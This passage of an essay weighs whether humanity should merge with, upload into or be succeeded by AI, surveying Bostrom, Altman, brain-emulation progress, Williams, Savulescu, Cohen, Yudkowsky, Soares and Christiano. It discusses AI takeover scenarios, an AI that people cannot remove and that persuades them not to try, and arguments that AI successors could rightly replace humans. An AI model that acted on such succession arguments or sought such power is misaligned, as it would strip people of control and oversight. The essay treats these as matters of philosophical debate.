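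Bostrom also needs to connect our present values with experiences nobody has had. A child cannot see what adults find in romantic love, and we may be just as unable to see the value of posthuman emotions. He considers a theory on which something is valuable for you if you would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and acquainted with it. On that theory, a posthuman joy could be good for us by our own standards even though we cannot picture it. He grants that fuller acquaintance might instead put us off, and offers his argument as a presumption that new information could overturn.

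The second claim runs into a difficulty about Joe Bloggs and Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into him if his own memories, aims and personality had to go. Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman without such losses. The person is most likely to survive if the change:

- adds capacities without sacrificing old ones, which the person can still use;
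- happens gradually, with each step freely and competently chosen;
- preserves memories, many basic desires and many relationships;
- makes sense as part of the person's own life story.

He adds that a change could fall short of this and still be good for the person. Growing up from infancy changes a person enormously, but nobody considers it a misfortune.

The comparison is imperfect because parents have already experienced the adulthood their children grow into. Approval from actual posthumans would not settle whether becoming posthuman is an improvement, either. Bostrom notes that most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living, contrary to what able-bodied people expect. Their judgment is good evidence that such lives are worth living, but not that becoming paraplegic is an improvement. Similarly, a posthuman's contentment would support Bostrom's first claim much more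 than his second. His argument is strongest for health, where each extra year would resemble years we already know, and it weakens as the new capacities become less familiar.

### Altman's argument from conflict

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that we have to hurry, whereas Bostrom's posthumans can take their time. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless we destroyed ourselves first. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members cared about each other. He thought it could take different forms, such as electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. In 2016 he had told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading, and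 that he would love it.

Others have turned Altman's argument about the fate of the species into a warning to individuals. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in The Nation, says that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more gently that humans will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

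Altman thought the merge had already begun, but his evidence is discouraging. Our phones tell us what to do, he wrote, and social media feeds determine how we feel. He found the algorithms very hard to resist, and was addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. He is describing people losing control to software that pursues its makers' goals, and nothing in his description would make the machines act in the interests of the people they merge with.

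On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation contrasts this with his 2017 essay and suggests that he meant to calm people alarmed by layoffs. The two statements are easier to reconcile than that contrast implies, because Altman already preferred merging to replacement in 2017, and a merged human would be augmented. In 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly".

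His description of the machines has changed. In 2017 he described AI as a potential rival that people should join because they were unlikely to stop it. If OpenAI can keep its systems as tools, most of that argument disappears, because people don't have to merge with a tool to be safe from it. Otherwise, his 2026 description of them as tools expresses a hope.

### How far the technology has come

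Moravec expected the wait to be mainly for computing power. In 1989 he estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion computer instructions per second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a simplified simulation of a mouse brain needs about 100 trillion operations per second, which a single current AI chip can perform, though it has too little memory to run the simulation. One chip now exceeds Moravec's figure for a human about tenfold, but researchers don't know what to simulate.

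The largest complete wiring map is of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. Google Research and the HHMI Janelia research campus published it in September 2026 after about a decade of work. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* cautions that such a map is not a digital copy of the fly, because it leaves out much of the cells' electrical and chemical behaviour. In mice, the largest densely mapped sample is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size amounts to 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

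The cost of mapping a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

A map also has to be matched with recordings of the brain at work. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. This is a particular problem for Moravec's operation, which requires the surgeon to read every pulse in a living patient. Present mapping methods need a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals and cut into very thin slices. These methods could lead to copies of dead people's brains, but they do little to advance the gentle replacement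 of a living brain that Moravec described. The Nation reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

Some working models look more advanced than they are. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls it "very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that a trained network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a fly's body (The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*). Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has captured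 a particular brain.

A much larger model simulates the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, its builders took the biological details from general databases of cells and connections. Researchers may learn a lot about mice from the model, but it does not preserve any individual mouse.

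### Could transformation arrive first?

Even optimists about uploading expect it to take decades. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now says it could be done in about five years for $100 million, and expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

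The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all predict superintelligence within five years, according to The Nation. They have a commercial incentive to make such predictions, but even if superintelligence takes fifteen years, machines built from scratch would probably come first. METR's review of Anthropic found that AI already speeds up AI development. Genetic enhancement of children is no quicker, because a child conceived today with improved genes would not be an adult until the mid-2040s.

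AI could also speed up brain research, and software that traces neurons has already helped make brain maps cheaper. But an AI able to solve uploading within a few years would itself be close to superintelligence, if not beyond it. Torres describes Silicon Valley's plan as first building an aligned superintelligence, then having it help people upload themselves and join it. In that case, merging could not protect us from a hostile AI, because we would need to have made the AI safe beforehand. People could still transform themselves first if governments or companies held AI back for long enough.

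### What would keep the human part in?

Even a merge that came in time might not last. Suppose a merged mind must send a share *h* of its work, step by step, through its biological brain, while the machine part does the rest *s* times faster. Computer designers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If the machine part of a merged mind is a thousand times faster than the brain, and the brain handles a tenth of the work, the whole mind runs only about ten times faster than an ordinary human. Cutting the brain's share to a hundredth makes it about 91 times faster, and removing the brain altogether makes it a thousand times faster. Anyone who merged to compete would have a strong reason to keep reducing the brain's share.

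Uploading removes this bottleneck, because the whole mind can run fast. But competition would then affect what the mind contains. Moravec predicted that uploads would share memories and skills, and that the incentive to swap your own talents for better ones "will be overwhelming". In the long run, you would remember mostly other people's experiences, and your own would be scattered among other minds. Moravec described this cheerfully, but it would defeat the purpose for people who merged with machines so that they personally could keep up.

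The human part might survive by setting the aims and leaving the work to the machine part, much as an elderly owner can control a firm whose business she no longer understands. Just as the owner depends on honest managers, the human part would need the machine part to be aligned with it. The human part's wishes would also have to require few resources, since a mind that spends its afternoons with its grandchildren has less time to invest than a rival that doesn't.

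People could agree to limit the competition, and Altman called for worldwide coordination in 2017. But if everyone can agree to keep a human part in every merged mind, they may also be able to agree to restrain the machines that made merging seem necessary. Restraining the machines might be harder, since merged people would have a personal interest in protecting their human part. Still, the competitive argument works only if people can't coordinate well enough to hold AI back but can coordinate well enough to protect the slower half of a merged mind. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a race. His conditions that people choose each step freely and sacrifice none of their old capacities are probably the first that a race would break.

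## The case for keeping the future human

Other people think humans should survive as humans, rather than turn into machines, and stay in charge of the world, even if someone could build a better kind of mind. Survival and control are separate goals, because humans could live comfortably without being in charge of anything. Both goals favor humans over other minds to some degree, which critics call a prejudice.

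### The charge of prejudice

Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism". Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and the philosopher Peter Singer made it popular, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. Singer objects to speciesism on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. He was thinking of animals, but the principle would also apply to a machine that had interests.

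The transhumanist James Hughes made the comparison with racism explicit in *Humanism for personhood*, from the think tank IEET, by calling the preference "human-racism". Hughes thinks being a person is what counts, and he follows John Locke in defining a person as a thinking being that can reason and recognise itself as the same being at different times. By that definition a brain-dead human is not a person, and a machine might be one.

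Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has applied the charge of speciesism to AI policy. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that future AIs will quite likely have interests that count morally, and that treating them differently because they run on silicon or came from deep learning is arbitrary. He thinks anyone who wants to treat them as property should give a specific ethical reason. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he says that people who want to slow AI down for the sake of the far future claim to care about everyone's well-being but rely on an "implicit speciesist assumption" that humans in particular must survive.

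This is a fair challenge to a utilitarian, because if only total well-being matters, it shouldn't matter which species has it. A utilitarian who prefers humans therefore has to argue that the machines would be less happy or would do more harm. Someone who openly cares about humans as humans avoids this inconsistency, but still has to explain why the preference is more justified than a racist's preference for their own race.

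### Williams's reply

The best-known defence of favouring humans is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture that the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave towards the end of his life. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe. But he thinks that calling us cosmically insignificant is the same mistake as putting us at the centre of creation, because both assume that there is a cosmic scale of importance. He argues that things matter only from somebody's point of view, so when we say that humans matter more, we need only mean that they matter more to us. In a short description of the lecture, printed in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accuses his opponents of projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

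Williams says that if we hear human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking anything else about them. Critics such as Singer would replace "human" with a list of qualities, such as self-awareness and rationality, and check whether each individual has them. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, human beings count for the same reason. The critic could instead say that the universe is better for containing those qualities, but that brings back the cosmic scale of value.

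Williams finds two differences between this preference and racism. First, few racists have thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without that support. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the preference innocent, since it might only show how deep the prejudice goes. Second, animals cannot ask for justifications or argue back, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a man who thinks this is the only question about women is already prejudiced.

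That second difference would disappear if we met beings who could argue with us, as in two of Williams's examples. If aliens arrived and proposed to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner on an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right, but myself." In his harder case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to destruction, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some other peculiarities.

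Williams's aliens only want to improve and manage us, which makes them closer to a benevolent AI government than to a replacement. Philosophers sometimes discuss the case as though the aliens would remove humanity itself. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the aliens on principle, and not just because we couldn't beat them. He expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters campaigning under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". They would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a Basque separatist appeals to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty all the time. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

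Williams wrote that the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this line but hopes that we wouldn't have to choose. It argues that if mere humans can come up with a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, wiser beings would surely adopt one too. However, that rule comes mostly from science fiction, and humans have treated less powerful societies much worse than it would allow.

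### Savulescu's answer

In a 2010 reply, Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who defends human enhancement, called Williams's lecture the most sophisticated defence of its view but rejected nearly all of it. Grau (2016) examines that reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and sides with Williams.

Savulescu says that the difference in how racists justify themselves is accidental, since a racist could stop inventing facts about intelligence and simply say that race is reason enough. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked in practice, not how they might work in some other possible world. Savulescu's argument is stronger. A racist who stopped giving bogus reasons would be no less racist, so a preference doesn't become acceptable just because it rests on no further reason.

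Savulescu also denies that he needs a cosmic scale. Pain is bad, he says, and this gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. If reasons depended on what we care about, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that Williams never tied reasons so closely to present feelings. For Williams, a person's motives include loyalties and long-term projects, and reflection or imagination can extend them, so indifferent parents may well have a reason they haven't noticed. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motives, a reason to care about humanity might be among them. This is a good reply, because Savulescu gives no argument for why pain would give us such a reason and humanity wouldn't.

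Savulescu most often complains that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but argues that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, which shows that "human" in the everyday sense was never a biological term.

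This answers the charge that Williams values human DNA for its own sake, but it makes his argument harder to use against machine successors. If silicon neighbours are human because they share our life, an upload might be human too, and perhaps so might a machine that had grown up among people. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to keep strangers from taking over, but it wouldn't guarantee a future for biological humans.

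Savulescu says that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way, just as a soldier might have good reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right. When Savulescu turns to morality, he says that on a view like his "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He thinks we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Singer answers similarly, but less hesitantly. He considers it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge would ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but if it really were the only way, he would side with the judge.

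Williams shows that people who resist need not be confused or secretly relying on a myth about our place in the cosmos, but he doesn't show that collaborators are making a mistake. He calls the resisters' slogan an ethical appeal in an ethical dispute, and someone who feels no loyalty to humanity can decline it. Savulescu is right that having a loyalty doesn't justify everything people do in its name. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher who rejects the preference for humans, complains in his reminiscence *Bernard Williams* that loyalty cannot justify the range of harm to animals that Williams presumably wanted to defend.

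McMahan's complaint matters less here, because refusing to hand over the world requires much less justification than harming someone. A family may keep its house even if a kinder and more talented family would make better use of it, but it may not burn down the neighbours' house. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could entitle us to decline to build our replacements, but it would not excuse mistreating machines that already have interests. This distinction answers part of Barnett's challenge.

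The case for loyalty to humanity also depends on the balance of power. Williams observes that critically minded people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups and to approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate animals, but in a succession they would be the weaker side. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. The comparison applies to humans facing machines that could overpower them, but not to a company deciding how to treat a weaker machine that it owns.

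### Cohen and the value of what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for keeping humanity, which doesn't depend on taking sides. In an essay published after his death, he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) use their own examples to explain Cohen's two forms of this bias.

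Cohen called the first form particular valuing. Suppose we could build a grander Great Pyramid of Giza, but only by demolishing the original. The new pyramid would be better, yet we might have enough reason to keep the old one, because we value that particular pyramid as well as its beauty. The second form is personal valuing, in which the thing may have no value in itself. A family keeps a shaky dining table because a dead relative made it, or because of the conversations they have had around it.

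Cohen thought both forms applied to human beings. He held that we should preserve them because they are valuable creatures, and also because "they are us". Even if genetic engineers could eliminate faults such as envy, he suspected that he would want to keep some of them, because they are part of the package that we cherish.

Shiller's case for replacing ourselves with happier artificial creatures takes into account the sacrifice present people would make and the well-being of their successors. If Cohen is right, this leaves out a further loss, because something valuable would cease to exist and a better replacement would not cancel that loss. Cohen also does not have to claim that humans are good because they are natural, which Shiller dismisses as ad hoc.

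Shiller's plan would let everyone now alive live out their life, so he could reply that it destroys nothing. But it would still end humankind, which, like a choir, continues by replacing its members. People who love a choir lose something when it stops recruiting and closes. Shiller also offers to keep a token number of people in small communities. That would preserve the species, but most human languages, cities and quarrels would still disappear.

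Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement could outweigh his bias, and that it might then be right to make the exchange while mourning what we had lost. His view therefore counts strongly against replacing humanity with something slightly better, but Shiller asks us to make way only for creatures who would live significantly better lives. Cohen's bias is still a reason against that proposal, but its weight is unknown. It would probably be decisive if the successors could live somewhere else at little loss to themselves, and much less so if every human displaced a thousand happier beings.

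Pugh and his co-authors suspect that Cohen's view may be just status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we happen to have. One test is to imagine that happy machines had been here first. By Cohen's principle, they should not have made way for us, even if we were somewhat better. That seems reasonable, so the principle is at least consistent. It will also protect machine successors once they exist and live well.

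Pugh and colleagues also object that Cohen cannot rule out human enhancement in general, because longer lives would preserve valuable people and improving human nature is different from replacing it "wholesale". This objection weakens Cohen's argument against Bostrom's gradual posthumans, but it does not help Shiller, who proposes wholesale replacement.

### Preferring one's own kind

Most people who dislike the idea of machine successors have read neither philosopher, and their reason is probably closer to the one AI researcher Nina Panickssery gave in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025). Successionists often ask her why value should require "biological meat-humans". She agrees that this would be hard to justify as a definition of value, but says the question misses the point. She prefers her own kind, and biology gave her that preference. She prefers her relatives to random people with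 similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

Panickssery accepts some kinds of change but rejects choosing a successor on the grounds that it is better than us. She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would even consider accurate uploads of her family, or editing herself gene by gene into her own distant descendant, if she could reflect on every step. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

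A commenter on Panickssery's post replied that he also had a biologically hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to sideline it. He is right that biology alone doesn't justify a preference, and that we have to decide which of our impulses to endorse. But most people still endorse loving their families after thinking about it, and few endorse revenge, so Panickssery's preference holds up under reflection in a way the commenter's doesn't.

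The argument is harder to extend from the family to the species. Moral philosophers use the term partiality for giving extra weight to our own kin or group, and many accept some of it. Pugh and colleagues say that you may plausibly save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but that you may not save one stranger instead of two because he is of your race. They suggest that partiality is justified only where it comes from an attachment that is itself valuable, as between brothers. No one has a close tie with eight billion people. Panickssery's examples suggest a possible answer, because nearly everyone belongs to some family or community that hopes to continue. Replacing humanity would end all of them together, so people could oppose it without feeling anything for the species as a whole.

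*Alignment and succession* goes further and recommends "a certain territoriality". It argues that people are entitled to have goals just because they have them, and that they and their descendants may keep living and holding power even if someone has proved that another arrangement would be "more optimal". A commenter called this self-defeating, since the post itself seems to argue that human survival is the better outcome. The objection fails if the post is claiming a right, because a right to refuse an arrangement doesn't depend on the arrangement being bad. But people who want to become uploads would have the same right to their goals, and perhaps AIs would too. Territoriality can therefore protect a human share of the future without giving humans a claim to all of it.

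### Religious and humanist defences

A religious believer can reject the premise that Williams and Savulescu share. As Williams notes, if human beings are a special concern of God, there is a cosmic point of view from which they matter. This would be a firmer basis than loyalty for keeping the future human, because even a human who felt no loyalty would be wrong to give humanity up. But it persuades only people who share the faith, and Williams thought that even many Christians had become less sure that God must care more about humans than about any other creature.

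In 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). He wrote that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, and that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Sigal Samuel quotes the line in Vox as an example of the most common response to successionism. People who respond this way look for fixed traits that make humans unique, and they welcome technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species.

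Samuel thinks this is inadequate, although she is not a successionist. She argues that there has never been a fixed human being to preserve, since farming changed the shape of our jaws and algorithms are now changing our attention. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". Samuel wants a new humanism for deciding which changes we should embrace and which we should refuse. She thinks it is urgent because several of the rich technologists drawn to successionism also want to escape democratic government, through space colonies or through private cities run by companies.

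Samuel does not think that humans should give way to a more valuable species, because value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Her argument, which is close to Williams's, explains why humans may refuse to be judged on a cosmic scale, but an AI that valued itself could make either argument. Samuel balances hers with an old Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper. One reads "I am but dust and ashes", and the other, which she thinks successionists have forgotten, reads "The world was created for me."

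Samuel concedes that humans keep changing, so the goal of remaining human doesn't specify how much change is too much. Torres also opposes posthumans but would stop much earlier than she would. But neither farming nor social media began with a decision about what humans should become. People who disagree about the right amount of change might still agree that they should make such decisions themselves.

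### A good ruler nobody can remove

Even if the AI governed well, Teslo would object to the handover that Scott Alexander has defended, in which people would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. If machines also did all the work, she sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

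If one generation voted to hand power permanently to an AI, its children would lose that choice without having consented. A defender of handover could reply that voters already delegate monetary policy to central banks and are still considered free, but a parliament can change the law and take that power back. A right to cancel the handover would be better in principle, but after fifty years of depending on a far more capable AI, people might be unable to manage without it, and the AI could probably persuade them not to try.

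Self-determination may also be dangerous. Humans governing themselves have fought world wars, and a wise AI might prevent the next one. Teslo notes that people in San Francisco consider survival ambitious enough, and that asking for more can sound like a child complaining about dessert during a famine. If the only choices were a benevolent AI ruler or extinction, most people would surely choose the ruler. Her objection to AI rule is much stronger against those who would choose it even if humans could survive without it.

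Even an AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes could leave some people without a say. One of Panickssery's commenters suggested that most humans might decide, on reflection, that having an unenhanced child was abuse. Panickssery replied that many supposedly positive outcomes would be undemocratic and strip people of agency. A human majority could oppress her in the same way, but she could still campaign against it, and its members would eventually die or change their minds.

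### What the public thinks

Samuel believes the average person would find successionism repugnant, and Panickssery expects most humans to oppose replacement by AI in the foreseeable future. But one of her commenters guessed that people's wishes differ too much for any outcome to please more than half of them. None of them cites a survey, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask the public directly whether it would accept AI successors.

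The nearest evidence is about extinction in general. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. Most ranked three outcomes in this order, from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers also asked which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. People who choose the latter think extinction is uniquely bad, beyond the number of deaths.

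Only 23 per cent chose it. The share changed when the researchers altered the question:

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to a very long and much better future | 77% |

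Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people normally concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering, and overlook the future that extinction would prevent.

The sterilisation version is the most relevant to Shiller's proposal that humanity should end without anyone being killed. Participants were more likely to see extinction as a special loss when the story involved no killing. The question asked only which gap between outcomes was bigger, so this doesn't mean they thought sterilisation was worse than a massacre. The study also didn't mention successors, so participants were presumably imagining a world with nobody left in it. Those who regretted the loss of a long and happy future might have regretted it less if machines were going to enjoy one, or they might have wanted that future for their own descendants.

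## The case for judging successors by what they value and feel

Some of the people most worried about AI do not insist that the future stay human. They would accept machines made of any material as successors if the machines cared about worthwhile things and could enjoy them. They object to building superintelligence soon because they think most of the minds we might build would not meet these conditions.

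### Fragile value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this view in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it reliably inherits human morality in detail, including what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He does not object to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and thinks the future will look like that if things go well.

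Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one of them could ruin the future. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find the best experience available and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they matched anything real, would feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped no one. A mind without consciousness might make real discoveries but never enjoy them.

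Yudkowsky treats some, but not all, parts of a future's value more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up. If one of them is zero, the whole product is zero. In *In Praise of Boredom* he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those few. That sounds less strict than requiring successors to inherit human values in detail, but wanting to befriend aliens doesn't imply being willing to leave them the universe.

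Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored of repetition. A mind looking for the best option needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile. Someone who wanted nothing but the best dinner, and had tried every restaurant in town, would go to the same one every night. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way. A superintelligence would not recognize its values as mistaken and correct them either, because it would have only those values to judge by.

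The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, gives the closest thing he has found to a formal argument that value is fragile. Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong measure of value that agrees with the right one in familiar cases. A powerful AI will search far beyond those cases for whatever scores highest. If the two measures no longer agree there, a top score is no evidence of real worth, and we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Similarly, exam marks reflect understanding quite well among ordinary pupils, but a pupil who will do anything for a perfect mark may steal the answers.

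Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the measures diverge. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different from us. Having no capacity for boredom is a much bigger difference than being a little more patient than most people.

A good future may be likely even if few possible futures are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, but compares this with flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at them. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that the paperclip maximiser is a stereotype, and that people too readily assume an AI would have alien or random preferences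 unless someone made extraordinary efforts to prevent it. Yudkowsky's essay is persuasive that a clever mind could want something worthless, but it is much less useful for judging how often the minds that companies actually train would do so.

### Tolerance does not come free

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Institute, argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that tolerance is as much a human peculiarity as anything else we care about. He sees no reason why an AI would automatically want to let other beings flourish in their own ways. He likes vanilla ice cream, and he also wants everyone, aliens included, to have ice cream that they enjoy. He doesn't mind whether an AI shares his taste for vanilla, but he does want it to share the broader wish.

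In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones politely say that they would love to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade instead because the humans are too strong. The humans suggest that all sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the drones reply that only humans think so. Any goodwill we feel toward the queen gives her no reason to return it.

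In another parable, an engineer is reassured that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI burns the Earth for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, each one different, that nobody watches.

Soares says he is stating his position, not arguing for it. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants the literal claim but disputes the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He argues that people care a bit about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. If an AI cared even slightly, it might leave us alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. In Soares's paraphrase of this reasoning, intelligent minds turned out a little kind in the one case we have seen, so we might start from even odds that an AI would be too. Arguments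 about the accidents of human history could lower that to perhaps 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways we would hate, and said he was arguing only against complete indifference. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. His argument is about whether humans would survive, which is only part of what worries Soares, because an AI could spare the Earth and still put on puppet shows everywhere else.

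### Christiano's good successors

In a separate post on the moral value of unaligned AI, Christiano asked which AIs we could reasonably hand the universe to. He uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI has its own aims, which might still be good.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be at least 90 per cent as valuable as an aligned AI. This standard is demanding, but it allows a successor to have some unusual preferences.

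He thinks enthusiasts for AI tend to confuse the question of whether an AI has moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake, with the question of whether the universe would be better if the AI got what it wanted. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares this distinction to our attitude to animals. Many people think a tiger's suffering matters, but they don't want tigers to run the country. Barnett's charge of speciesism therefore supports treating AIs well much more strongly than it supports leaving them in charge.

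Christiano thinks the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they do, depends on comparing them to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something distantly related to profit. He admits that neither comparison is close. He also expects companies to be able to build AIs so good at winning sympathy that anyone who doubts the automated PepsiCo would look like a monster.

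Even so, he disagrees with colleagues who think that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He appeals to the golden rule. If we would want aliens in our position to give us a chance, perhaps we should sometimes give one to minds unlike ours. To show that such a successor is at least possible, he describes an experiment that he himself calls insane:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth, and keep restarting until evolution produces a civilisation.
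2. Test whether its people are nice, in the sense that they would hand over their own world in the same way if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction.
3. If they are, show them the real world shortly before they reach our level, and give them the keys.

If every nice civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to risk extinction. The simulated people would not be trying to do what we want, but it is hard to say why their future would be worth less than ours. Christiano doubts it would matter if their planet were 10 per cent smaller.

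A reader objected that we would trust these people only because we expected them to share many of our values, so they would be aligned after all. That is largely right, and Yudkowsky could accept it too, but Christiano's question is still worth asking because a mind might come to share our values without anyone having worked out how to write them down or make the mind obedient. If creating such a mind is easier than alignment, it would be a useful second plan. The experiment itself does not seem easier, since we would have to predict how aliens would behave once they had real power.

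Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs might be good enough to make up for about a quarter of the expected value we would lose by building them, but said that more thought could change his estimate to zero or to over 90 per cent. He considered how good they would be probably the most important question in moral philosophy to study now, because the range is so wide, so few people work on it, and, unlike most other questions, it can't wait until after we have built aligned AI. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because it would give people longer to think before doing anything irreversible.

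### Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He does not expect intelligence alone to produce any of these traits. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclips, but music seems to be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI ruthlessly optimised for one goal might have none. Millions of copies of a language model might look like a population of individuals but behave more like a hive mind.

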